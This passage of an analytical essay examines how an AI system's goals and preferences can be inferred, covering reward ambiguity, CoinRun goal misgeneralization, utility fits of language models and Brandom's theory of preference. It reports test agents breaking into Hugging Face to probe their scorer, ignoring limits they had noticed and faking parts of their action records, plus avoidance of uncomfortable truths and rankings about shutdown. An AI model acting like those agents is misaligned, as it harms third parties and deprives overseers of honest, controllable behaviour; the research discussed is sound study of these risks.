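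An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goals than one that doesn't, because how often it chooses one option over another shows the size of the gap between their utilities, as in the Bradley-Terry model. This works only if the observer knows exactly how the errors depend on the reward.

Combining two kinds of data about an agent helps identify its goals when each kind rules out goals that the other allows. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. They suggest observing the agent in several environments instead.

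The remaining ambiguity often does no harm while the environment stays the same, because the candidate rewards mostly lead to the same actions. It matters when the environment changes. For example, an agent might choose between waiting, for 7 points, and tossing a fair coin. Under one reward, the toss gives 5 points however the coin lands. Under another, heads gives 10 points and tails gives none. The toss averages 5 points under both rewards, so the agent waits. If the coin is replaced with one that always lands heads, an agent with the first reward still waits, but an agent with the second starts tossing. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when enough of the environment changes, data from the old environment can leave the reward in the new one almost completely undetermined.

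Something similar has happened with a trained agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had required the same moves throughout training, so nobody could have told from the agent's training behaviour which description would still be accurate once the coin was moved.

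CoinRun is an old and very small example, but it is unusually clear because the researchers could build levels where the two goals called for different behaviour. Even those levels don't distinguish "get to the right-hand end" from, say, "touch the last wall", just as any finite list of examples fits more than one rule. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that "true" goals might be the ones that keep predicting behaviour when conditions change. This is a good reason to prefer "get to the right-hand end" to "get the coin", although its predictions could also fail after some later change.

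### Goals and mistakes

Someone could still argue that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin all along but was bad at getting it in unfamiliar levels. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choices alone can't rule out such explanations.

They describe an agent by its reward together with its *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, biases included. The results in the table above assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. To see what happens, suppose the accounts assistant always reads the summary and never checks the invoices. At least three agents would do exactly that:

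| Planner | Reward for summary | Reward for invoices | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Summary |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Summary |
| Indifferent: takes the summary whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Summary |

The first agent likes reading the summary, the second dislikes it, and the third doesn't care. Similar agents can be constructed for any policy, however complicated. The first agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for everything else, which is essentially Shah's function again. The second agent's reward and planner are both the reverse of the first's. More observation can't show which reward is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the entire policy. *Any* reward is compatible with any policy, since the planner might ignore the reward.

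The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By that measure, the three explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, because each adds very little to a description of the policy. The second differs from the first by only a couple of minus signs.

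Explanations that people would find reasonable are probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case without proving it. For example, if an irrelevant number affects how much shoppers will pay, a full account has to include the strength of that bias, which seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour the wrong explanations. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem only because they specify in advance that an agent pursues a goal by taking one of the best actions, apart from random errors.

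Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share some of these, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. They compare their result to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further premises.

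The anti-rational agent is the least worrying part of this result. If a program stores a number for each option and always picks the lowest, engineers call the numbers costs, and nobody concludes that the program prefers the options it avoids. A functionalist can exclude the anti-rational reading by definition, since a state that drives an agent away from an option doesn't play the role of a preference for it.

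Less extreme cases are harder to dismiss. The smoker might value cigarettes and pursue them well, or value health and pursue it badly. Both explanations fit everything he does, and people do disagree about which is right. The two employees had the same kind of disagreement about the accounts assistant, and to settle it they need to decide which of its choices were mistakes.

This doesn't show that Brandom is right, because a mentalist can reply that the goal and the bias are different parts of the agent, and that a researcher could look inside to find out which one was responsible for a choice. On this view, "normative assumptions" are ordinary hypotheses about a mechanism. But the researcher would still have to explain why one part counts as the goal and the other as interference with it.

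### Inconsistent by what standard?

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen used another version of his dinner-guest example to raise a related problem about consistency. The guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. This breaks a standard consistency condition, under which adding an option that the agent doesn't choose should never change which of the others it picks.

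The guest's behaviour is odd if he only wants fruit, but it makes sense if he also wants to avoid taking the last apple. Sen concludes that choices are consistent or inconsistent only relative to something outside them, such as an aim, a value or a norm. The statements "it is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other whoever makes them, but taking an apple and declining one do not contradict each other in themselves.

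If Sen is right, an agent that violates a choice axiom has not necessarily made a mistake. It may just lack the kind of aim for which the axiom makes sense. For example, losing three pennies to a money pump is bad only for an agent that would rather keep them. Similarly, Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third option could shift a language model's choice between the first two. Whether that is a defect depends on what the model was trying to do, or should have been doing.

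Sen's argument gives less support to the normative account than it might seem to. It appeals to something outside the choices, which can be a norm but can also be a plain aim, and a defender of revealed preference can treat an aim as one more disposition. She can also describe "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options. But she can't call the guest's choices inconsistent without first assuming something about what he is trying to do.

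### Evidence other than choices

People who investigate the goals of real AI systems rarely rely on choices alone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents could have been looking for the answers to their tasks, or for information about the program that would score their work. Either goal would have given them a reason to search Hugging Face's systems.

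METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding the scorer and less interested in stealing answers. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes while working out what to do next.

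METR's investigators used an AI system to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their transcripts for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it picked a single main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

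The agents' beliefs help explain their interest in the scorer. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They also thought that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check. An observer who didn't know about this false belief would have struggled to understand what the agents were doing, much like the observer who watched Sam eat the wasabi.

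The agents also often wrote in their chains of thought that what they were doing went beyond their assigned tasks, and a few raised ethical concerns, but this very rarely stopped them. The attack itself could not have revealed this awareness, because an agent that recognises a limit and ignores it can behave exactly like one that never noticed the limit.

None of this evidence is fully reliable. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the agents' point of view, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions, although the cases METR found were all small tests.

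A chain of thought is also model output, so a strict behaviourist can treat it as more behaviour that a proposed goal has to fit. To use it as evidence of what the agents wanted, the investigators had to assume that an agent's written reasons were related to why it acted, and decide how much weight to give those reasons when its actions suggested a different goal.

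## What do utility fits of language models show?

Most research on the values of language models uses simpler evidence than the messages between agents that METR's investigators could read. Researchers ask a model to choose between two options in each of thousands of pairs, then fit a utility function to its answers. These functions often fit well, but researchers disagree about what a good fit shows.

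### Choices between described outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They compiled 500 one-line outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They described two outcomes at a time to a model, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, and asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order. They call their data stated preferences, since the models don't receive the outcomes they pick.

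There are 124,750 ways to pair 500 outcomes. The researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them, concentrating on pairs that earlier answers had left in doubt. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a σ² of 0.5, the model predicts that x is chosen over y 84% of the time. If both have a σ² of 2, x is chosen only 69% of the time.

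The researchers tested the fit by using it to predict choices between randomly drawn pairs of outcomes that they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Cycles also became rarer. Choosing at random produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%.

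The researchers also offered models gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the utility that a model's choices implied for each gamble with the expected utility of the gamble's outcomes. The difference was smaller for more capable models, so their choices fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory more closely.

A random program is a weak baseline, however. Many randomly drawn pairs are easy, like the kayak and the asteroid, and a model that could only tell good news from disasters would get those right. The 92% therefore shows that GPT-4o's answers have a clear overall order, but it is weaker evidence of how GPT-4o ranks outcomes that are close in value.

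The overall result has held up in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They used outcomes about countries, religions, animal species and policies, and fitted utilities separately for each model and topic. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the worst fit predicted 88.9%.

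### How many lives for one?

The most widely discussed results of Mazeika and colleagues are "exchange rates" between lives. They report that, in the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices, one life in Japan is worth roughly ten in the United States, and the model's own wellbeing is worth more than that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

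To calculate these rates, they asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, a measures how much the number matters, and b is the utility of a single life. Suppose a is the same for both countries. Then the number of American lives that match one Japanese life is the N at which a ln N + b_US = b_Japan, which gives

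N = exp((b_Japan − b_US)/a)

Olli Järviniemi warned in a comment on the paper that such exchange rates are easy to misread. The rate is a point at which two fitted curves have the same value, and GPT-4o may never have faced the corresponding choice. The phrase "willing to trade" suggests instead that the model decided whom to save and sacrificed ten Americans.

The rate also depends heavily on a. In a made-up example (the numbers are not GPT-4o's), a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 72% of the time. If the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1, this corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.58. If a is 1, one Japanese life then matches 1.8 American lives. If a is 0.25, it matches ten. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference for one nationality, or from a different serious defect, a mild preference combined with low sensitivity to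 how many people each option saves.

Another difficulty is that the question presents each outcome as an observation about the world without describing the background circumstances. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may assign low utility to the news that cancer has been cured if it believes this has already happened. Similarly, a report that doctors saved some people from a disease could suggest different circumstances in different countries. A model's ranking may therefore partly reflect what it infers from the news rather than how much it values the people involved.

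The results are still good evidence that nationality affected GPT-4o's answers, because the fitted curves would coincide for any value of a if the model's choices treated all nationalities equally. They are only weak evidence about how many people it would sacrifice.

### Retraining the utilities

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with more acceptable ones. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B play six people per question, with ages, jobs and incomes drawn from US census data. Then they trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each outcome about as often as the simulated citizens did. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it had not seen in training.

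The new questions had the same A-or-B form as the training questions, so this result alone doesn't show that the training changed anything else. Open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, are a better check. The model named the option with its highest fitted utility in 36.6% of these questions before training and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the model still mostly uses its utilities, but even before training it usually named an option other than the one with the highest utility.

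Buchanan and Foster tried something similar with attitudes to risk. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. They read the open models' preferences from the logits and estimated the other models' preferences from repeated answers.

Such choices can reveal an attitude to risk. Suppose the utility of an investment is its expected return minus r times the square of its standard deviation. The safer investment then has a utility of 0.05 − 0.01r and the riskier one has a utility of 0.12 − 0.04r. A model that maximises this utility picks the safer one if r is above about 2.33. Other pairs of investments have different thresholds, so a series of choices narrows down r.

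All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees, so an investor's portfolio could depend on which company's model she asked. Buchanan and Foster then trained one open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. On the revealed-preference account, a developer can therefore give a model a new, orderly preference by training it on the right answers, at least for choices like these.

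### Tasks that models have to perform

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made models do the tasks they chose, whereas in the experiments so far a model's choice had no further consequences for it. Each model named its choice on the first line of its response and then started work. The 20 models came from ten providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

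In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and a long version with twice as many items. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A model might choose the short version just to write less, so Wang and colleagues compared tasks that required the same amount of text. Even then, models usually picked the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones.

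This *tedium aversion* was greater in more capable models. The correlation with capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before they answer and 0.58 among nine that don't, though the second correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Wang and colleagues find the result surprising because developers want models to do tedious work. But the three tedious tasks, unlike the three creative ones, have right and wrong answers. A model that strongly tends to avoid mistakes might also choose 40 temperature conversions over 80, since a longer list gives it more chances to make a mistake. To separate tedium from the risk of error, researchers would need boring tasks that are hard to get wrong, such as copying the same word repeatedly.

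In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked models which of two questions they would rather answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but 20 were what the researchers call "leisure" questions. To create these, they first let models write about anything they liked, which mostly produced contemplative essays on topics such as memory and attention. Another model then wrote questions that might have prompted such texts. For example, it turned a piece on fungi into a casual question about what makes fungi so special.

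Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine categories of real ones, often by hundreds of points on the Elo scale. This scale, used in chess, is another way of writing Bradley-Terry utilities. An option with a 200-point lead over another is chosen about 76% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%.

The models tend to choose questions that call for the kind of text they write when nobody gives them a topic. This does not establish the rest or enjoyment that the word "leisure" suggests. Some of the preference could also be for phrasing, because a language model wrote the leisure questions but not the others, although Wang and colleagues told it to imitate the messy style of real users.

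To find what made questions more or less attractive to the models, the researchers also had the models label each question on 15 features. One was "uncomfortable truth", or how likely the person asking was to find an honest answer unwelcome. With the other features held constant, a high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points compared with a low rating. If two questions were otherwise alike, a model would choose the uncomfortable one only about 14% of the time. All 20 models showed a strong aversion to such questions.

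For comparison, a high risk of harm lowered a question's score by 120 points and explicit obscenity lowered it by 463, while a high potential for a helpful answer raised it by 204. Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". They think training has taught models to stop flattering users openly, but that models still avoid situations where honesty would displease someone.

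The avoidance seems real, but the reason for it is less certain. The main analysis uses each model's own labels, which may exaggerate the effect if a model is more likely to label a question uncomfortable when it is already disposed to avoid it. The overall pattern remains when Wang and colleagues instead use the most common label from all 20 models, although uncomfortable truth is one of the features for which the two methods differ most. A model that picks another question also hasn't misled anyone, because nobody was waiting for an answer to the one it avoided. It could make the same choices to avoid displeasure, to avoid hurting people, or to avoid topics on which it was penalized for mistakes in training.

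A final experiment used professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark by OpenAI. Models tended to favour professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. They agreed less about these tasks than about the Quora questions, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 for sectors of work and 0.79 for categories of question.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs differently. As Wang and colleagues describe the design, a model plays a game for points but faces a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earns the maximum. A model that prefers to avoid shutdown should be willing to give up some points. In several cases involving shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power, models in Anthropic's Claude family showed only a weak trade-off or none, and many of their responses were unstable. A model can thus rank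 "stop an attempt to shut you down" consistently among other outcomes without giving up much to bring it about.

### Picking whatever comes first

Many models have a *position bias*, a tendency to pick the first or the second option whatever it is. Wang and colleagues measured it by adding a bonus for position to the Bradley-Terry model. When two GDPval tasks were otherwise equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B chose the first option by odds of 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second by about 40 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller biases on average.

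Position bias can create cycles. Wang and colleagues showed each pair once, in a random order. If a model always picks the first option, the random order determines every choice, and about a quarter of all sets of three options will form a cycle. A model can therefore produce fewer cycles because it ranks the options more consistently, or just because it has less position bias.

This affects one of the main findings, that more capable models produced fewer cycles on the Quora questions (correlation −0.67). Without the six models with a bias of 200 Elo points or more, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which could be chance with only 14 models left (p = 0.13). On the GDPval tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25 (p = 0.42).

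Wang and colleagues consider the figures for all 20 models more representative, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause. They are right for judging whether someone could exploit the model with a series of trades. The smaller set is more informative about whether capable models have better-ordered preferences over the options themselves, but it leaves the answer uncertain.

Mazeika and colleagues accounted for the order of the options by averaging each model's answers over both orders. They argue that a model that answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it picked the same outcome in both orders when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. They also found that averaging made the utilities predict choices better.

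However, a preference that is weaker than the position bias would look much the same. Suppose a model prefers X to Y by 100 Elo points and adds 400 points to whichever option comes first. It picks X 95% of the time when X comes first and 15% of the time when X comes second. The average is 55%, which looks close to indifference, although without the bias the model would pick X 64% of the time. Averaging will usually preserve the order of the options, but it can distort the distances between them. Buchanan and Foster's results are consistent with this, since moving an option mostly changed the strength of a model's preference and not its ranking.

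### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the wording and context of the questions affected their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the instructions, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long, unrelated code. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities remained highly correlated across the different versions.

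These changes leave the model's task the same, but Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied it in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes while working on a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, and with no such task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

The researchers first compared the effect of these contexts with that of smaller changes, using questions such as which of two countries "has better vibes". With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. Chance alone would produce a significant result in about one comparison in 20, so the temperature had no clear effect.

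They then fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each context. The overall order barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from two contexts. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Both can be true because nuclear war stays near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's near the top, while outcomes closer together change places. Some of these changes matter for safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

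Exchange rates were less stable still. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, counting "no change" as zero. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this spread is expected, because the largest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the smallest. The ratios also compare utilities, not numbers of lives or dollars, so if a model values the second million dollars less than the first, a doubled ratio doesn't mean that it would give up twice as much money. But the shifts are large enough that anyone quoting an exchange rate should say how the researchers asked the questions.

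A defender of stable preferences could reply that a model helping with a Reddit post chooses what suits Reddit, and that these choices don't reveal its own preferences, just as a speechwriter's drafts don't reveal her politics. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants. But a question that asks only for "A" or "B", with no other task, is also a context, and a model answering it may also be predicting what its user wants to hear.

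There is less evidence about newer models. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which also found that choices shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered only a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

### Does the system value what the order ranks?

A model's choices can be orderly even if the order changes with the wording, and a stable order may still rank things that the model doesn't value. The data strongly support the claim that capable models make orderly choices between described outcomes. They partly support the claim that the order is stable. It survives paraphrase, but when the task changes, only its broad outline survives, and the finer rankings and exchange rates do not. There is much weaker support for the claim that models value what the order ranks.

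Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that the ranking reflects something inside the model, as mentalists would expect. They trained *linear probes*, simple statistical tools that predict something from a model's internal activity, to predict the utility of an outcome. The probes did little better than chance on a very small model but came close to the fitted utilities on Llama 3.3 70B. However, a probe shows only that the information is there, and the model might use it only to answer questions about its preferences.

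Their experiments with politicians also raise a doubt about whether fitted utilities show a model's own values. They told a model that it was a particular politician, such as Joe Biden, and fitted utilities to its answers in the usual way. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The method finds a structured set of preferences for each role, but nobody would conclude that the model itself holds all of these politicians' values. A researcher who treats the utilities fitted without an assigned role as the model's own needs some further reason to think that the default assistant isn't another role.

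Zhou and Ackerman tested the claim more directly by using the preferred outcomes as rewards. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. If a model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which ranked high or low in that model's utilities. Three other models then judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake. The entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

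The models had room to improve, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the researchers added a plea to try hard. What the sponsor would fund also affected the results. When the money would go to a harmful cause, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to reject them, and did not consult the models' own rankings.

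The rankings may still reflect preferences. A human translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both, because she thinks every client deserves her best work. But something that functions as a preference should affect an agent's behavior in at least some situations outside a survey, and here it had no detectable effect.

Wang and colleagues come closer to showing that models value what they rank, because the models they tested acted on their choices. On the revealed-preference account, these stable choices are enough to show it, and Wang and colleagues say they use the word "preference" only descriptively. Someone who holds the normative account can accept all their data and still ask whether a model that picks the long list of temperatures has gone against anything it was committed to. The Elo scores don't show whether it has, because they record only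 how often a model picks each option.

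## Why does Brandom treat a stated preference as a commitment?

Anyone who claims that a model has violated a commitment has to explain what a commitment is and how an agent comes to have one. Brandom does so by asking what people are doing when they say "I prefer A to B". He starts within rational choice theory, with two changes Gauthier made to the economist's notion of preference, and argues that both make the most sense if stating a preference commits the speaker to something.

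### Gauthier's two changes

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected the purely behavioural view of preference, which defines an agent's preferences as whatever its choices maximise, because it conflicted with his attempt to derive morality from rational choice. He argued that it is rational to make agreements that benefit everyone, and to keep them even when breaking one would benefit the agent more. Nobody can state this claim under the behavioural definition, because keeping the agreement would just reveal a preference for keeping it.

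His first change was to count what people say they prefer as evidence of their preferences, even when it conflicts with what they choose. His second was to separate *raw* preferences, which people just find themselves with, from *considered* preferences, which survive experience and reflection. Only considered preferences give an agent genuine reasons to act.

Brandom thinks the first change is right whether or not Gauthier's moral theory is. One reason is that we want to call people irrational if they are disposed to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But if preferences are whatever the choices maximise, such a person has no preferences among the three options, since no utility function fits those choices, and it isn't irrational to have no preferences. If we define preference by choice in a theory of rationality, we therefore can't use the theory to criticise one of the clearest examples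 of irrationality.

Akrasia causes the same problem. If choice defines preference, the smoker who says he prefers health really prefers smoking, and the theorist has to explain away what he says. If what he says also counts, he has conflicting preferences, and we can at least call him irrational.

Brandom also sees no reason to treat evidence about preferences differently from evidence about beliefs. If a man says the ice is too thin to hold him and then walks across it, he has given conflicting evidence about what he believes, and we don't assume that his walking settles the matter.

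An economist could object that speaking is also behaviour, so the smoker has merely chosen to say some words. Brandom replies that the content of the words matters. The smoker's sentence is about smoking and health, and he also chooses between these when he lights the cigarette, so what he says can conflict with what he does.

### What makes a word mean "prefer"?

On the economist's definition, "I prefer A to B" is true if the speaker is disposed to choose A over B. Gauthier can't use this definition for the smoker, who isn't disposed to choose health. He also can't say that the smoker expresses a preference by using the word "prefer", since the question is what gives that word its meaning.

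Brandom imagines a foreign language with a single verb for comparing options, here called "glim". Its speakers say "I glim opera to musicals" when they are disposed to choose opera, but some people who always go to musicals also say it, and other speakers accept this as correct. "Glim" might mean "prefer", in which case these people have a preference they don't act on, or it might mean "choose or admire more", in which case they merely admire opera. Brandom asks what would make one translation right and the other wrong. He thinks Gauthier has no answer, because Gauthier stopped defining preference in terms of choice without offering another definition, and so has not said what a preference is.

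Brandom's own answer is that anyone who says "I prefer A to B" undertakes a commitment to reason in the following way:

- *If* doing X is necessary and sufficient to bring about A,
- *and* doing Y is necessary and sufficient to bring about B,
- *and* it is impossible to do both,
- *then*, in the absence of competing commitments, do X.

Suppose Ana says she prefers listening to Bach to listening to Brahms. If one hall is playing Bach tonight and another is playing Brahms, she is committed to choosing the first hall. If she stays at home and has to pick between two radio stations, one playing each composer, she is committed to the Bach station. The same holds for any two actions where one would let her hear Bach and the other Brahms, so her statement covers situations she has never thought about. Brandom calls this a pattern of *practical reasoning* because it leads from beliefs, such as which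 hall is playing what, to a conclusion about what to do.

This also determines whether "glim" means "prefer". If someone says she glims opera and then picks the musical for no particular reason, the word means "prefer" if other speakers can criticize her for going against her statement, but not if she can answer that she never said anything about where she would go.

Ana's statement commits only Ana, so her sister can go to the Brahms concert without breaking a commitment. This is how Brandom accounts for the idea that preferences are subjective.

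Baier (1988), in *Rationality, Value, and Preference*, describes Jill, who would rather dance with Jack but sits out the dance because her mother has forbidden it. Baier says that Jill acts against her preference, and that this is not irrational if her mother's prohibition is an adequate reason. On Brandom's account, her preference committed her to dancing only if no other commitment of hers stood in the way. An observer who sees a mismatch between an agent's words and its choices therefore needs to know its other commitments before concluding that it has failed to live up to its words.

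### What kind of commitment?

Brandom (1998), in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, compares this kind of commitment to what people take on when they make a claim, rather than to a promise. Ana doesn't owe it to anybody to listen to Bach, and she can change her mind at any time without penalty. Until she does, though, her statement has consequences. If going to the Bach concert means missing dinner, a commitment to go is also a commitment to miss dinner, whether or not she likes the idea.

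Brandom calls two commitments incompatible if having one rules out being entitled to the other. For example, he could promise to drive a friend to the airport at ten and also promise to take his son to rowing practice at the same time, but he couldn't be entitled to both commitments.

He says that someone with cyclic preferences has incompatible commitments in this sense. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can act on all three preferences as long as she chooses between two options at a time. They conflict when all three options are available, because whichever she takes, she is committed to taking one of the others instead.

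Brandom's treatment of the smoker is less convincing. In the later essay, he says the smoker's stated commitment is incompatible with a commitment implicit in the smoker's habit. But Brandom's argument depends on distinguishing commitments from dispositions, and here a mere disposition to smoke seems to count as a commitment.

In the 1998 paper, Brandom avoids this difficulty by explaining the smoker's failure without saying that the smoker is committed to cigarettes. He distinguishes "I should stop smoking" from "I shall stop smoking". When the smoker says "I should", he attributes a commitment to himself, much as he might attribute one to a friend. When he says "I shall", he acknowledges the commitment in the way that normally leads a competent agent to act. Weakness of will occurs when attributing the commitment to himself doesn't have the effect that acknowledging it normally has.

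### The bank employee's necktie

Gauthier might try to define preference without mentioning commitments, as whatever must be added to beliefs to give someone a complete reason to act. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that beliefs alone don't provide one. If I believe that it's raining and that only an umbrella will keep me dry, I still need a preference for staying dry before I have a reason to open the umbrella.

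Brandom objects that this definition explains preferences in terms of reasons, whereas Gauthier wants to explain reasons in terms of preferences. Brandom also objects that we would already have to know what counts as a reason to apply the definition.

The definition is also too broad. A bank employee about to leave for work might know that bank employees are obliged to wear neckties. This obligation and her belief that she is a bank employee going to work seem to give her a reason to put on a necktie, even if she doesn't care about neckties, rules or her job. The obligation would therefore count as one of her preferences, which is not what people mean by the word.

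Someone could insist on calling it a preference anyway, but Brandom points out that obligations and preferences give reasons to different people. The 1998 paper illustrates this with three pieces of reasoning:

| Reasoning | What someone can say to endorse it | Who has the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only an umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella | "I want to stay dry" | The person who wants to stay dry |
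| I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie | "Bank employees are obliged to wear neckties" | Every bank employee |
| Repeating this gossip would harm someone to no purpose, so I shall not repeat it | "It is wrong to harm anyone to no purpose" | Everyone |

Brandom thinks some philosophers recognise only the first kind of reason and others only the third. *Humeans*, who follow David Hume in tracing every reason for action to a desire, try to reduce the other two kinds to the first. Kant denied that a mere inclination could be a reason at all. Brandom's minimal kantian accepts all three kinds. She can treat wanting to stay dry as a good reason to open an umbrella, but she denies that all reasons are like that.

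### Considered preferences

Gauthier's second change, from raw preferences to considered ones, leads Brandom to the same conclusion. Suppose a woman prefers a job in the city to a job in the country. When she works out what taking the city job would involve, she realises that she would have to give up her dog. If she would rather keep the dog than have the city job, her preference for the city job doesn't become a considered one.

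A stated preference can also fail to be a commitment because the person doesn't expect it to last. Brandom's example is someone who says she prefers electing the city council by districts but would probably change her mind if she looked into it. She has told us what she is inclined to say, but she isn't offering it as a reason for anything.

This kind of reflection requires words. To ask what follows if she prefers the city, the woman must be able to state her preference in a sentence that starts with "if". A man who always takes the seat nearest the door, but has never noticed and couldn't say so, can't ask what follows from his preference, weigh it against anything or give it as his reason, even though it affects where he sits. Brandom calls such preferences *rationally inert*. On his view, the aversion to tedious tasks that Wang and colleagues measured in language models would give a model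 a reason to choose the short version of a task only if the model could also state that aversion.

Brandom describes a considered preference as one that the agent *endorses*, meaning that she takes herself to be entitled to it and is prepared to justify her actions by it. But if reflection is a way of deciding which commitments to endorse, there seems to be no good reason to limit it to preferences. The woman could reflect in the same way on whether to keep her promise to look after her father, or whether her present employer is entitled to more notice, since these are commitments too. Gauthier's account of reflection therefore allows the reasons he wanted to exclude.

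Brandom admits that his reconstruction leaves out part of Gauthier's account. For Gauthier, even considered preferences don't settle what an agent finally has reason to do, because a rational agent that has made a fair agreement holds back from maximising their satisfaction. Brandom's version has only commitments and entitlements to them, and he leaves open how it could accommodate this restraint.

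### Does a desire to keep the job do the work?

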